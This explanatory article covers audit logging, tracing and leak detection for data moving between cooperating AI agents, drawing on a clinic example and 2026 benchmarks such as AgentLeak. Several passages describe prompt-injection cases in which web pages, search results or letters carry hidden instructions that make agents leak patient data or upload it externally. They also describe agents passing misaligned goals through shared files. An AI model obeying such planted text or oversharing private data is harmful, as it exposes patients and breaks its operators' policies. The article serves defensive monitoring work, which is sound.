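# Audit logs and anomaly detection for tracking data that spreads between AI agents

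## How data moves between agents and what a log can show

An audit log is a record of what a computer system did, kept so that people can check it later. Anomaly detection means searching such records for activity that departs from the usual or permitted pattern. Both are old practices in ordinary computing, but they are harder to apply when several AI agents work together. This is because the agents exchange data in free text, reword it and store some of it for later, and much of this never reaches the answer a user sees.

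An agent here is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) running in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a database query or a calendar entry. Software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next step.

### A clinic with three agents

For example, a clinic might run three AI agents. An intake agent reads patient records, a scheduling agent books appointments, and a reporting agent writes a weekly summary for the managers. All three can read and write to one memory store, a database of short notes that lasts from one day to the next. A patient arrives with a new diagnosis of epilepsy and needs a follow-up visit.

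The orchestration layer assigns work to the agents, passes messages between them and collects their results. Each model also has a harness around it, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines as all the code that runs between one model call and the next. The harness assembles the prompt, runs the tools, condenses the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. The model only emits text, and the harness or the orchestration layer turns that text into a message, a query or a stored note. Nearly every movement of data therefore passes through ordinary code that can log it. However, an agent that can run arbitrary commands, for example, may move data by a route that the harness does not log.

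When the intake agent asks the scheduling agent to book the visit, it delegates, which means it hands over a task together with some data. The scheduling agent needs a name, a phone number, the urgency and the appointment length, but not the word "epilepsy". But the intake agent's model writes each message from scratch, so it could paste in the whole record unless someone has built a check into the orchestration layer to prevent this.

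### Seven channels

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a set of test scenarios for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, lists seven channels through which sensitive data can travel. The following examples show these channels in the clinic.

| Channel | How the diagnosis could travel |
|---|---|
| Final output | The intake agent's reply to the receptionist mentions epilepsy. |
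| Inter-agent message | The request to the scheduling agent contains the full patient record. |
| Tool argument | The intake agent checks insurance cover and puts the diagnosis into a query that needed only a policy number. |
| Tool result | The scheduling agent opens a calendar entry, and the calendar returns a comment that the intake agent left there. |
| Shared memory | The intake agent saves a note: "Patient 4471, epilepsy, prefers mornings." |
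| System log | The harness copies the whole prompt into a debugging log that the software supplier can read. |
| Stored file | The intake agent saves a summary of the visit in a shared folder. |

El Yagoubi and colleagues class inter-agent messages and shared memory as internal channels and the other five as external, meaning they cross the system's boundary, where conventional security tools can inspect them. The division is useful but rough, because an external tool can also carry data between agents, as the calendar in the table does with the diagnosis. Agents can also swap one route for another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used system prompts to give agents misaligned goals. When they switched off the dedicated memory interface, some agents passed those goals on through shared files.

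Inspecting only the final output leaves six of the seven channels unmonitored. In one healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that contained nothing improper, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Across their benchmark, inter-agent messages also leaked data more often than final outputs did.

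### Copying, influence and storage

The same channel can carry data in different forms. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of propagation, each of which calls for different evidence.

Data moves most plainly when an agent copies or rewords content. For example, a patient record contains "epilepsy", the message to the scheduling agent contains "seizure disorder", and the calendar entry contains "neurology, recurrent episodes". The calendar entry shares no words with the record, but a nurse would still recognise the condition. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, a web page contains a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in a research memo, reworded rather than quoted. The agent's memo names the patient's cancer and the drug, but a search for the note's original wording finds nothing.

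Data can also change a decision without appearing in the result. Suppose the scheduling agent reads the diagnosis and picks a double-length slot in the room with the EEG machine. The booking holds only a name, a time and a room. Cai and colleagues define this kind of influence by a counterfactual: the agent would have acted differently if it had received something neutral in place of the data. In their example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit everything it gathers to an outside address, and the agent then calls an upload tool instead of the tool it would normally use. A simple text match would find something in that case, because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the upload call, but it would not find the diagnosis in the clinic's booking. This sort of influence is often the purpose of the system, since the clinic presumably wants a diagnosis to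 affect how long the visit lasts.

Storage adds a delay between saving data and using it. The intake agent saves its note about patient 4471 on Monday. On Friday the reporting agent searches the memory store for the week's events, finds the note and includes it in the managers' summary. Cai and colleagues give a commercial example, in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day one and the figure appears in an operations report on day four. The log of the later session begins with an ordinary memory lookup. Cai and colleagues list storage separately from copying and influence, but it can combine with either. The Friday summary might repeat the note, or the note might only affect what the summary covers. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) examines memory that can look benign while affecting a model's later output. A reviewer who checks such a store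 for suspicious entries may find none.

### Traces, spans and lineage

Much of the vocabulary for recording this comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging how software handles a request. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one run. They share a trace identifier, and every span except the top one also holds its parent's identifier, so the spans form a tree. In the clinic, the top span of Monday's trace covers the patient's intake. It has three child spans, for reading the record, writing the memory note and calling the scheduling agent. The span for the scheduling call has its own child span for the calendar entry.

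Friday's summary starts a new trace with a new identifier. OpenTelemetry provides span links, which tie an operation in one trace to a later operation in another. But links are optional, and the software that reads the memory note on Friday can create one only if it has the identifiers of the span that wrote the note on Monday.

Tracing was developed for conventional services, which call each other through fixed interfaces, so a record that the billing service called the address service largely shows what data passed. Agents compose their inputs and outputs as they run, so *Agent System Operations* (2026) argues that an agent trace has to capture the content at each step as well as the path. In its example of a refund, that content is the customer's request, a policy agent's intermediate output, the call that a tool agent then makes, and a verifier agent's result. Standard instrumentation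 does not necessarily record this content. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still in "Development" status in April 2026, cover an agent's name, its identifier and the number of tokens (word fragments) it used, but make the text of its messages opt-in. With that option off, the clinic's trace would show that the intake agent called the scheduling agent and how long the message was, but not the diagnosis it contained.

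Four more terms describe the data itself, as opposed to the operations.

- **Source:** a point where data of concern enters. For the diagnosis, it is the query to the patient database.
- **Sink:** an action through which the data could do harm, such as emailing the weekly summary or sending a request to the insurer.
- **Lineage:** the recorded chain from a piece of data back to where it came from. A sentence in Friday's summary might lead back to a memory note, from the note to the intake agent's write, and from there to the database query.
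- **Label:** a tag that travels with the data and states its origin, trust level or sensitivity.

Cai and colleagues study attacks from outside, so they define a source more narrowly, as a tool whose results may contain text that an attacker controls. The clinic also has to worry about sources that it trusts completely. Shah and Kathrotia cover both cases by giving each piece of text two labels, one for integrity (how far to trust its origin) and one for confidentiality (how sensitive it is). The diagnosis scores high on both, while a web page that the intake agent reads scores low on both but can still do harm if it contains an instruction. The labels are useful only while they stay attached to the text. If the harness condenses ten notes into one and drops their labels, a later check can't apply any rule that depends on them. Shah and Kathrotia point out that current tracing standards have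 no place for trust and sensitivity labels, so ordinary tracing records the tree of operations without them.

### Why complete logs can still miss a flow

Suppose each of the clinic's agents keeps an accurate log of its own activity, and Friday's summary mentions a new patient with epilepsy.

| Time | Agent | Entry in that agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | Intake | Read patient record 4471 |
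| Monday 09:03 | Intake | Sent a task to the scheduling agent |
| Monday 09:04 | Intake | Wrote a note to memory |
| Monday 09:05 | Scheduling | Created a calendar entry |
| Monday 09:06 | Scheduling | Wrote a note to memory |
| Friday 16:00 | Reporting | Searched memory and received six notes |
| Friday 16:01 | Reporting | Emailed the weekly summary |

Every entry is true and no agent's log has a gap, but the table does not show how the diagnosis reached the managers. It may have come from the intake agent's note. The intake agent may instead have put it in the task message, and the scheduling agent may have repeated it in its own note. It may even concern a different patient, whose note was written the week before. The logs lack an identifier that would show whether the note one agent read is the same note another agent wrote.

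Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this gap in the 90 studies they reviewed for *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. They concluded that existing methods record local activity (model calls, tool calls) extensively, but interactions between agents much less consistently. They argue that a record of an interaction must include who took part and how they were related, as well as what happened at each end.

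*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance (the study of where data and decisions came from), never counts order in time as a relation between two steps. If the scheduling agent acted two minutes after the intake agent sent its task, the timing alone does not establish that the task led to the action. According to the survey, a log can establish that an agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have differed without it. Establishing that takes an experiment, such as replaying the run with the message removed. The survey therefore distinguishes between links that the software recorded as they happened, links that a person or a model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent itself declared. It rates the agent's own declarations as the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a note it never mentions.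 Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the log for much the same reason.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that if a system did not record where data came from when writing it to memory, an auditor can inspect only what the memory contains now. For example, if a clinic's software has merged Monday's patient notes into the line "epilepsy referrals are rising", an investigator can read that line but has no record linking it to patient 4471's notes.

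### Movement, permission and harm

The question "Did the diagnosis leak?" combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the data moved, whether the clinic's rules allowed it to move, and whether the movement harmed anyone. El Yagoubi and colleagues similarly distinguish internal exposure (an agent processes the data), effective leakage (the data crosses a boundary against policy) and real harm (an unauthorised person obtains or exploits it).

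A good log can show where data moved, at least when the text was copied. Whether the move was permitted depends on a rule that someone has to write down outside the log. El Yagoubi and colleagues write this rule as an allowed set, which lists the few fields a task requires and can differ from channel to channel. The clinic might let the scheduling agent see "needs a long appointment" but not the diagnosis, or it might decide that its schedulers need both. A message containing the diagnosis would violate the first rule but not the second. Whether the move caused harm usually depends on facts that no agent handles, such as whether a manager forwarded Friday's email to someone outside the clinic.

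The distinction affects how to read published leak rates. *AgentLeak* counts a leak whenever one agent sends another a message containing an unneeded field, even if both agents belong to the same organisation and no outsider has seen the message. One justification is data minimisation, the principle in European and American privacy law that organisations should limit even internal sharing to what is necessary. Another is that every extra copy gives an intruder more to find. This seems a reasonable standard for a hospital, but the resulting rate measures excess sharing, not the number of patients harmed.

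### Mistakes and attacks

Half of the 1,000 scenarios in *AgentLeak* involve no attacker. Data leaks in them because of misconfiguration, a framework's default behaviour or a model that outputs more than the task requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes how this could happen in a research group. An agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared knowledge base. A colleague later asks what the group has been doing, and the agent's answer reveals an unpublished line of work, even though everyone involved behaved normally. Shared memory can also fail more simply, when a search returns notes that belong to a different user.

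In the records, such accidents can look just like attacks. Suppose the intake agent sends the scheduling agent a complete patient record. Perhaps a developer wrote "always give full context" into the intake agent's instructions, or perhaps the agent had just read a referral letter containing hidden text that told it to attach everything. The message is the same in both cases, and so is the span that records it. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that diagnosing faults and investigating attacks require the same records, so one log can serve both. But a detector that looks only at the message can't distinguish the two cases, so the clinic won't know whether to correct an instruction or investigate who sent the letter. To tell them apart, the clinic needs a log that also records what the intake agent read before it wrote the message.

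## Deciding which data flows to watch

Before anyone can check a log for violations, someone has to write a set of rules called a flow policy. The policy lists the sensitive fields and states which agent needs which field for which task, and any other transfer counts as a violation.

### Writing a flow policy

It is easier to start from a task than from an agent, because the same agent needs different data for different jobs. For booking a follow-up visit, the clinic's policy might look like this:

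| Sender | Recipient | Channel | Permitted fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Scheduling agent | Message | Name, phone number, urgency, appointment length |
| Intake agent | Insurer | Tool argument | Policy number |
| Intake agent | All three agents | Shared memory | Patient number, preferred times |
| Reporting agent | Managers | Weekly summary | Number of visits |

The diagnosis isn't in any row, so its appearance anywhere violates the policy, even in a place nobody thought of, such as a calendar comment.

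The list of sensitive fields has to go beyond database columns. Ogundoyin and Ikram tracked private data through teams of agents in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026). Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash forwarded structured identifiers, such as phone and account numbers, in at most 3.7% of cases, but they forwarded internal notes in 36.4% and criminal history in 63.6%. A policy that covered only the identifiers would have missed most of the private data the agents forwarded.

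The wording of a permitted field also matters. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a set of privacy tests for agents shared by a workplace team, gives the example of an employee who is unavailable from 10 to 11 because of a medical appointment. Whoever schedules the meeting needs the hour but not the reason, so the policy should permit only the hour. In the *PiSAs* tests, a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly used 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, compared with 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task. The policies in *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for agent teams, also list other names for a permitted field and the facts that agents may safely derive from it. In the clinic, the policy could let agents derive "needs 60 minutes" from the diagnosis.

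Gupta and colleagues give each fact two labels, one for whether the task needs it and one for which people may see it. The labels can differ, since a nurse may be entitled to see a diagnosis that isn't needed to book the visit. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) also treated data minimisation and access boundaries as separate risks when they tested agents on 12 ordinary tasks. When Gupta and colleagues asked IT specialists to check a sample, the specialists matched 86.5% of the labels for need and 80.6% of those for access. A clinic should expect similar disagreements among its staff, and it is better to settle them before the alerts start. The clinic also has to log the permission in force at the time. Wang and colleagues don't count an agent's name as permission information, because it doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do.

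### AgentLeak's formula

*AgentLeak*, the benchmark behind the seven channels described earlier, turns a flow policy into a test that software can run. A run contains a leak if there is at least one field v and one channel C for which both of these hold:

v ∈ V \ A  and  sim(v, content(C)) > τ

- **V** is the vault, the set of all sensitive fields in the scenario. The median vault has 29.
- **A** is the allowed set, the fields that the task requires. The median is 3.
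- **V \ A** is everything in the vault that is not in the allowed set, typically about 26 fields.
- **content(C)** is the text that passed through the channel.
- **sim** is a score for how closely that text conveys the field's meaning.
- **τ** (tau) is the threshold above which the score counts as a disclosure. El Yagoubi and colleagues set it at 0.72.

Suppose the intake agent's message mentions "recurring seizures". Epilepsy is in V but not in A, so if the message scores 0.85 against epilepsy, the run contains a leak. The message also contains the patient's name, which would score higher, but the name doesn't count as a leak because it is in A.

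Two specialists in each domain, such as a healthcare compliance officer, rated how necessary each item was. An item entered the allowed set A only if both rated it at least "probably required"; otherwise it was forbidden. This partly explains why the allowed sets are so small.

The formula has no term for the recipient. Ogundoyin and Ikram object that AgentLeak therefore can't express that a field may be proper for one agent and improper for the next. The remedy is to replace the single set A with a set for each combination of task, recipient and channel, as in the clinic's table. In their test, 2,092 disclosures should have been stopped. A policy that ignored recipients let 50 of them through, all permitted fields sent to an agent with no right to them, while a policy that included recipients let none through. The gain is only 2.4%, but these scenarios permit so few fields that few could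 be sent to the wrong agent.

A rule about recipients also requires a channel that identifies the recipient. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's traces, only memory reads and messages between agents did this. For a memory write or a stored file, the clinic's rule has to cover everyone who can open it.

### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. They ran every scenario on five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. After they excluded 21 failed runs, 4,979 traces remained. Each trace contains two attempts at the same task, one by a single agent and one by a coordinator that delegates to a worker.

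The detector first searches for canaries (unique strings planted in the data) and then for structured identifiers such as card numbers. In the third stage, a small language model checks whether the text conveys a forbidden field in other words. On 1,000 test segments, the first two stages found 18% of leaks and all three found 93.4%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

The single agent's output leaked in 43.2% of traces. With two agents, the final output leaked in 27.2%, the messages between them in 68.8% and shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9%. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the drop in output leakage may not come from using two agents, because the coordinator also received a more structured prompt. Tool arguments leaked in 62% to 86% of scenarios, but they tested only 100 scenarios per model. They did not measure tool results or stored files at scale.

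An audit of the output alone would have missed about 61% of the traces that leaked. The paper reports that such audits miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all traces, including those with no leak. In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces, the output was clean while a message or memory entry leaked. This 41.7% is the difference between the 68.9% of traces that leaked anywhere (about 3,430) and the 27.2% that leaked in the output. Dividing 2,076 by the 3,430 leaking traces gives the 61%. The last column below gives the corrected figure for each model.

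| Model | Output leaked | Messages leaked | Output clean, internal channel leaked | Leaking traces an output audit misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% | 61% |

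Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least of the models tested, but an output audit would have missed a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. When a model rarely leaks data in its final answers, an output audit finds little even if the messages between agents contain leaks, so a good result is weak evidence that those messages are safe.

Even 61% is a share of traces, not of individual disclosures. The software recorded only whether each channel leaked, so a message with one forbidden field counts the same as a message with twenty.

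Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks (software libraries for building such teams), messages leaked data in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference from 68.8% to attacks, which the smaller test left out. But messages leaked data in 69.3% of the main experiment's attack-free traces, so attacks can't be the reason. Their breakdown of leaks by detector stage adds up to 226 detections, far fewer than the number of leaking traces. They also call their rates lower bounds because the detector misses some leaks, but this ignores its false alarms, which accumulate over a run. If a run has five harmless segments and the errors are independent, a detector with a 4.8% false-positive rate will flag at least one of them about 22% of the time. However, a specialist who reviewed 100 of the flagged leaks confirmed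 94, so false alarms probably don't account for most of the result.

*Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy in conversations between agents, criticises AgentLeak for testing whether data can be extracted rather than whether cooperating agents disclose it by accident. The 69.3% figure largely counters this criticism because it comes from traces with no attacker.

### Whether permitted data counted as a leak

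A more serious problem is that the paper defines the allowed set A inconsistently. The formula excludes permitted fields, and the text describes checking each channel against its own allowed set, but a table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under the table's rule, A is empty for messages, so the intake agent commits a violation when it gives the scheduling agent the name of the patient to book.

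The choice could greatly change the message figure. With an empty A, the 68.8% would mostly measure how often agents pass each other any data from the record, which their work usually requires. The figure also couldn't be fairly compared with the one for final outputs, because the two channels would be judged by different standards.

The results suggest that the detector used the allowed sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages leaked in 28.1% of traces. If any mention of a vault field had counted as a leak, its coordinator would have had to delegate more than 70% of its tasks without mentioning any field, even a name. That seems unlikely, but this inference rests on one number.

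Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiments give better evidence that the problem is real. They reused 485 of the scenarios and followed one forbidden field in each, so permitted data couldn't inflate their count. They still found a leak somewhere in 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios. They also report that removing permitted disclosures lowered leakage by only 0.19 percentage points in a comparison of frameworks. We can learn little about the allowed sets from this second result, because a count of forbidden fields includes almost no permitted disclosures to remove.

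El Yagoubi and colleagues count internal transfers as leaks for the data-minimisation reasons already described. They claim to measure only policy breaches and the conditions that raise the risk of real harm. They argue that oversharing alone may break Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "minimum necessary" standard in American health privacy law and Quebec's Law 25, but concede that an organisation that fully trusts its agents and secures its logs might accept oversharing.

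Their own tests support minimisation as a criterion, provided the allowed set isn't empty. In 120 scenarios, they masked every field outside the allowed set before it entered a message or memory. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell only from 78.6% to 73.9%, so the agents had mostly been sharing data they didn't need. When they banned all sharing of sensitive data between agents in 50 other scenarios, task success dropped to between 35% and 65%. A monitor built on that stricter rule would often raise alerts about necessary work.

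### Newer models and larger teams

AgentLeak tested models from 2024 in teams of two agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran their 485 scenarios with two to ten agents in three arrangements: a coordinator with workers, peers that can all message one another, and a hierarchy with sub-coordinators. The share of scenarios with a leak hardly changed, but the data reached more agents. In attack-free runs on the open model Qwen3-32B, the forbidden field reached an agent outside the original pair in 35.3% of scenarios with a seven-agent coordinator team and 49.9% with a seven-agent hierarchy. Ogundoyin and Ikram deliberately gave the added agents no permissions, so these figures apply when someone enlarges a team without updating the policy.

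The model and framework mattered at least as much as the arrangement. In the larger teams, the field reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini but only 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. With the same model, leakage ranged from 43.4% in the AutoGen framework to 0.3% in Google's Agent Development Kit. These differences are so large that a clinic has to measure its own leak rate rather than rely on figures from another system.

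Gupta and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of 2026 on 265 workplace scenarios and instructed them to put privacy first. In the table, "need" is the share of unneeded facts that the agents used or passed on, and "access" is the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent. The central design routes all messages through a coordinator, while the peer design lets agents contact each other directly.

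| Model | Single agent: need | Central: need | Central: access | Peers: need | Peers: access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 16.6% | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 16.1% | 11.0% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 16.0% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

These numbers can't be compared directly with AgentLeak's much higher 68.8%, because they measure the share of facts leaked, not the share of traces with a leak, and they count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts. If a scenario held ten unneeded facts and each leaked independently at GPT-6 Astra's central rate of 15.6%, about 82% of scenarios would still contain at least one leak. So the table doesn't show whether newer models leak in fewer runs than the 2024 models did, but it does show that current models still leak even when the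 prompt tells them to protect privacy. The team designs also reduced task accuracy. GPT-6 Astra completed 76.3% of tasks correctly as a single agent but 33.7% in the central team.

Memory changed where violations occurred when Gupta and colleagues gave peer agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol both private stores and a shared one. Unneeded facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, partly because the agents looked things up and sent fewer messages, so a monitor that watched only messages would have recorded an improvement. But access violations rose from 14.9–28.0%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 35.6–50.0%.

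Agents may behave differently in much larger groups. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a month on a social network of thousands of agents. Agents were eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. OpenAI's models violated privacy in 45.3% of cases, compared with 19.95% on an earlier single-turn benchmark. The benchmarks use different tests, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the social setting. The eightfold difference is more useful for monitoring because it suggests checking for further disclosures soon after one appears in a shared space.

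### Ranking the channels

Most organisations cannot inspect every channel equally closely, so they need to prioritise. One workable method is to score each forbidden flow from 1 to 3 on three questions and multiply the scores.

- **How sensitive is the data?** Contact details score 1, financial data 2, and diagnoses or identity numbers 3. El Yagoubi and colleagues' severity weights give a similar order: 1.0 for a diagnosis or social security number, 0.8 for a salary and 0.5 for a phone number.
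- **How many can read it?** One agent or person scores 1, several within the organisation 2, and anyone outside it 3.
- **How long does it stay?** Data that disappears when the run ends scores 1, data with a deletion date 2, and data with none 3.

Suppose the clinic clears its calendar every month, never clears its memory store, and can't control how long the insurer keeps a query.

| Forbidden flow | Sensitivity | Readers | Time kept | Score |
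|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the insurance query | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Diagnosis in shared memory | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Diagnosis in a calendar comment | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Phone number in shared memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Diagnosis in the request to the scheduling agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The scores only rank the flows, so a flow that scores 18 isn't six times as bad as one that scores 3. They cover the consequences of a single leak but not how often it happens, because published rates vary too much to use. Once the clinic has a few weeks of its own logs, it can move frequent leaks up the list.

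The request to the scheduling agent ranks last here, but it still merits a lightweight automatic check because messages leaked most often in AgentLeak. In AgentLeak's two-agent teams, messages leaked in 68.8% of traces and at least one measured channel leaked in 68.9%, so a check on messages alone would have flagged nearly every leaking run. Gupta and colleagues' results with memory are the reason to check other channels too. The request's low score also depends on no copy being kept. If the clinic logs full messages, the log is another channel with its own readers and retention period.

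Counting the readers requires knowing how the framework shares information. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared agent hierarchies built in AutoGen, where agents restate information in each new message, with ones built in LangGraph, where agents share a common state. When data could reach the added agents only through at least one intermediary, it reached at least one of them in 2.8% of AutoGen runs and 60.3% of LangGraph runs. In a shared-state system, every agent that can read the state counts as a reader, however far it is from the source.

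However, counting everyone a reader might forward the data to is a mistake. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a rule that blocked a permitted transfer whenever the recipient had some path to an unauthorised agent. They dropped the rule after it blocked 14 of 17 legitimate transfers.

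## Collecting the records and protecting them

The clinic now has a list of forbidden flows and needs records that would reveal any that occur. Software must record each transfer, and the clinic must be able to trust that record months later, when it may be the only evidence left.

### Inside the framework or at the boundary

Instrumentation puts logging code inside the agent framework or harness. For example, a developer might wrap the function that sends messages between agents so that it writes a record every time it runs. Boundary interception puts the logger outside the agent system, at a point that the agent's traffic must cross, such as a gateway in front of the tools, a network protocol or the operating system.

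Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logging describes tools that work inside an agent and tools that run outside it. AgentTrace, an example of the first kind, wraps the methods of a Python agent and records their arguments and return values. AgentSight, an example of the second, uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of its probes monitor the encryption library, where prompts and replies are still readable text. Others monitor the kernel, which handles files, processes and network connections.

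Suppose the intake agent writes and runs a script that uploads a saved visit summary to an outside address. The harness records that the intake agent ran a script while handling patient 4471, but it doesn't record the upload, because the script did that itself. A kernel probe records that a process opened the file and contacted the address. But if all three agents run inside one program, its record doesn't show which agent's task was responsible.

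| What the clinic wants to know | Instrumentation | Tool gateway | Operating-system probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and for which task | Yes | Only if the request carries identifiers | Only by matching processes and times |
| What one agent told another inside the same program | Yes, if a developer wrapped that function | No | Only as part of the next model prompt, with no clear sender |
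| What a script did after the agent started it | No | Only if the script uses the gateway | Yes, for files and connections |
| What an agent did on a supplier's servers | Only if the supplier shares its logs | Only for calls through the clinic's gateway | No |

Most of the logging methods in the survey use instrumentation, and only a few combine it with boundary interception. The survey found a gap in records of interactions between agents, but this finding is based on a small sample, the 16 of its 90 studies that deal with logging itself. The table suggests that the gap exists because a logger at one end of a handoff doesn't record what happens at the other end.

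*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, argues for boundary records because an investigator needs to know what crossed the network, not only what a framework's developers chose to log. For a system like the clinic's, though, instrumentation should come first, because only the harness can reliably link an action to its agent and task. Any agent that can run commands also needs a boundary record. To join the two kinds of record, the harness can log the process number and start time of each command it launches, and the clinic can match them against the operating system's records. The start time is necessary because operating systems reuse process numbers.

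### Passing identifiers through a handoff

Joining the records of two agents requires information that travels with the task. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, call this the audit context. Besides the trace and parent identifiers used in ordinary tracing, it includes the chain of people and agents on whose behalf the current agent is acting. In the clinic, it would work like this:

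1. The receptionist asks the intake agent to arrange a visit. The orchestration layer creates a trace identifier, T1, and records the request as event E1.
2. The intake agent's model asks to delegate the booking. Its harness records the delegation as E2, with trace T1 and parent E1. The record names both agents and the permission granted, which is to write to the calendar for the next half hour.
3. The harness sends the task to the scheduling agent and attaches T1, E2 and the chain "receptionist, intake agent". This information travels beside the message, for example in an HTTP header, so the model neither writes it nor edits it.
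4. The scheduling agent's harness reads the context before it calls its own model, and adds the scheduling agent to the chain.
5. When the scheduling agent creates the calendar entry, its harness records the call as E3, with parent E2, and passes the context on. The calendar service then writes a record of its own with trace T1 and parent E3.

An investigator who starts from the calendar entry can now follow the parents back from E3 to E2 and E1. Each missing piece of context causes a different failure.

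| What the handoff drops | What the investigator is left with |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Two complete runs and nothing to connect them. If the scheduling agent received five tasks that minute, timing won't show which one came from the intake agent. |
| Parent identifier | One workflow in which either of two handoffs could have led to the calendar entry. |
| Delegating agent's identity | A calendar entry by the scheduling agent, with no sign of who asked for it. |
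| Permission | A complete chain of requests, but no way to tell whether the scheduling agent was allowed to act on them. |

A single component that drops the context can leave every later record unlinked to the earlier ones. If each handoff preserves the context 95% of the time, only about 77% of chains with five handoffs stay intact (0.95⁵). Shared logins also hide who did what. If all three agents use one password for the calendar, its log can't show which one acted, whatever the harness recorded. Kühlewind and Birkholz build their chain on OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. Many real systems include a step that uses a cookie or an API key instead, and Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked how the chain should continue in that case.

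The harness has to attach the identifiers because text in a message can be forged. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment that tested a simple check of where data came from. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to tie each tool result to the call the harness had issued and to ignore any claim of origin inside the text.

An agent's identifier may also change while its work continues. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that a user can start a second agent with the same inputs and memory as the first, so investigators may have to combine the two agents' logs. If the clinic restarts its intake agent every night under a new identifier, it needs a record that links the old identifier to the new one.

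The context can itself leak information outside the organisation. If the clinic sends the full chain to the insurer, the insurer learns who took part in the workflow and roughly how large it was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain at the organisation's boundary with an opaque identifier. The clinic keeps the mapping, so it can still trace the insurer's record back to E1.

### OpenTelemetry, the IETF draft and Microsoft's logs

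None of the available standards for this is finished. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to model calls, tool calls and agent steps, so that tools from different companies can read one another's traces. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) explains that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status, and the new repository had no official release. Wang recommends adopting them anyway.

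The conventions have changed quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes from version 1.37 to 1.41, including new conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting agents to tools), document retrieval and whole workflows. Version 1.37 also replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that searches for the old name would find nothing in records that use the new one, and the clinic could wrongly conclude that there was no problem. The clinic should therefore stay on one version until it chooses to upgrade, and then send a test event through every alert.

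Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal has less formal standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They published the first version in May 2026 and replaced it on 7 September. The current version is an individual submission that no working group has adopted. It belongs to no publication stream, its field names are placeholders, and it expires on 11 March 2027.

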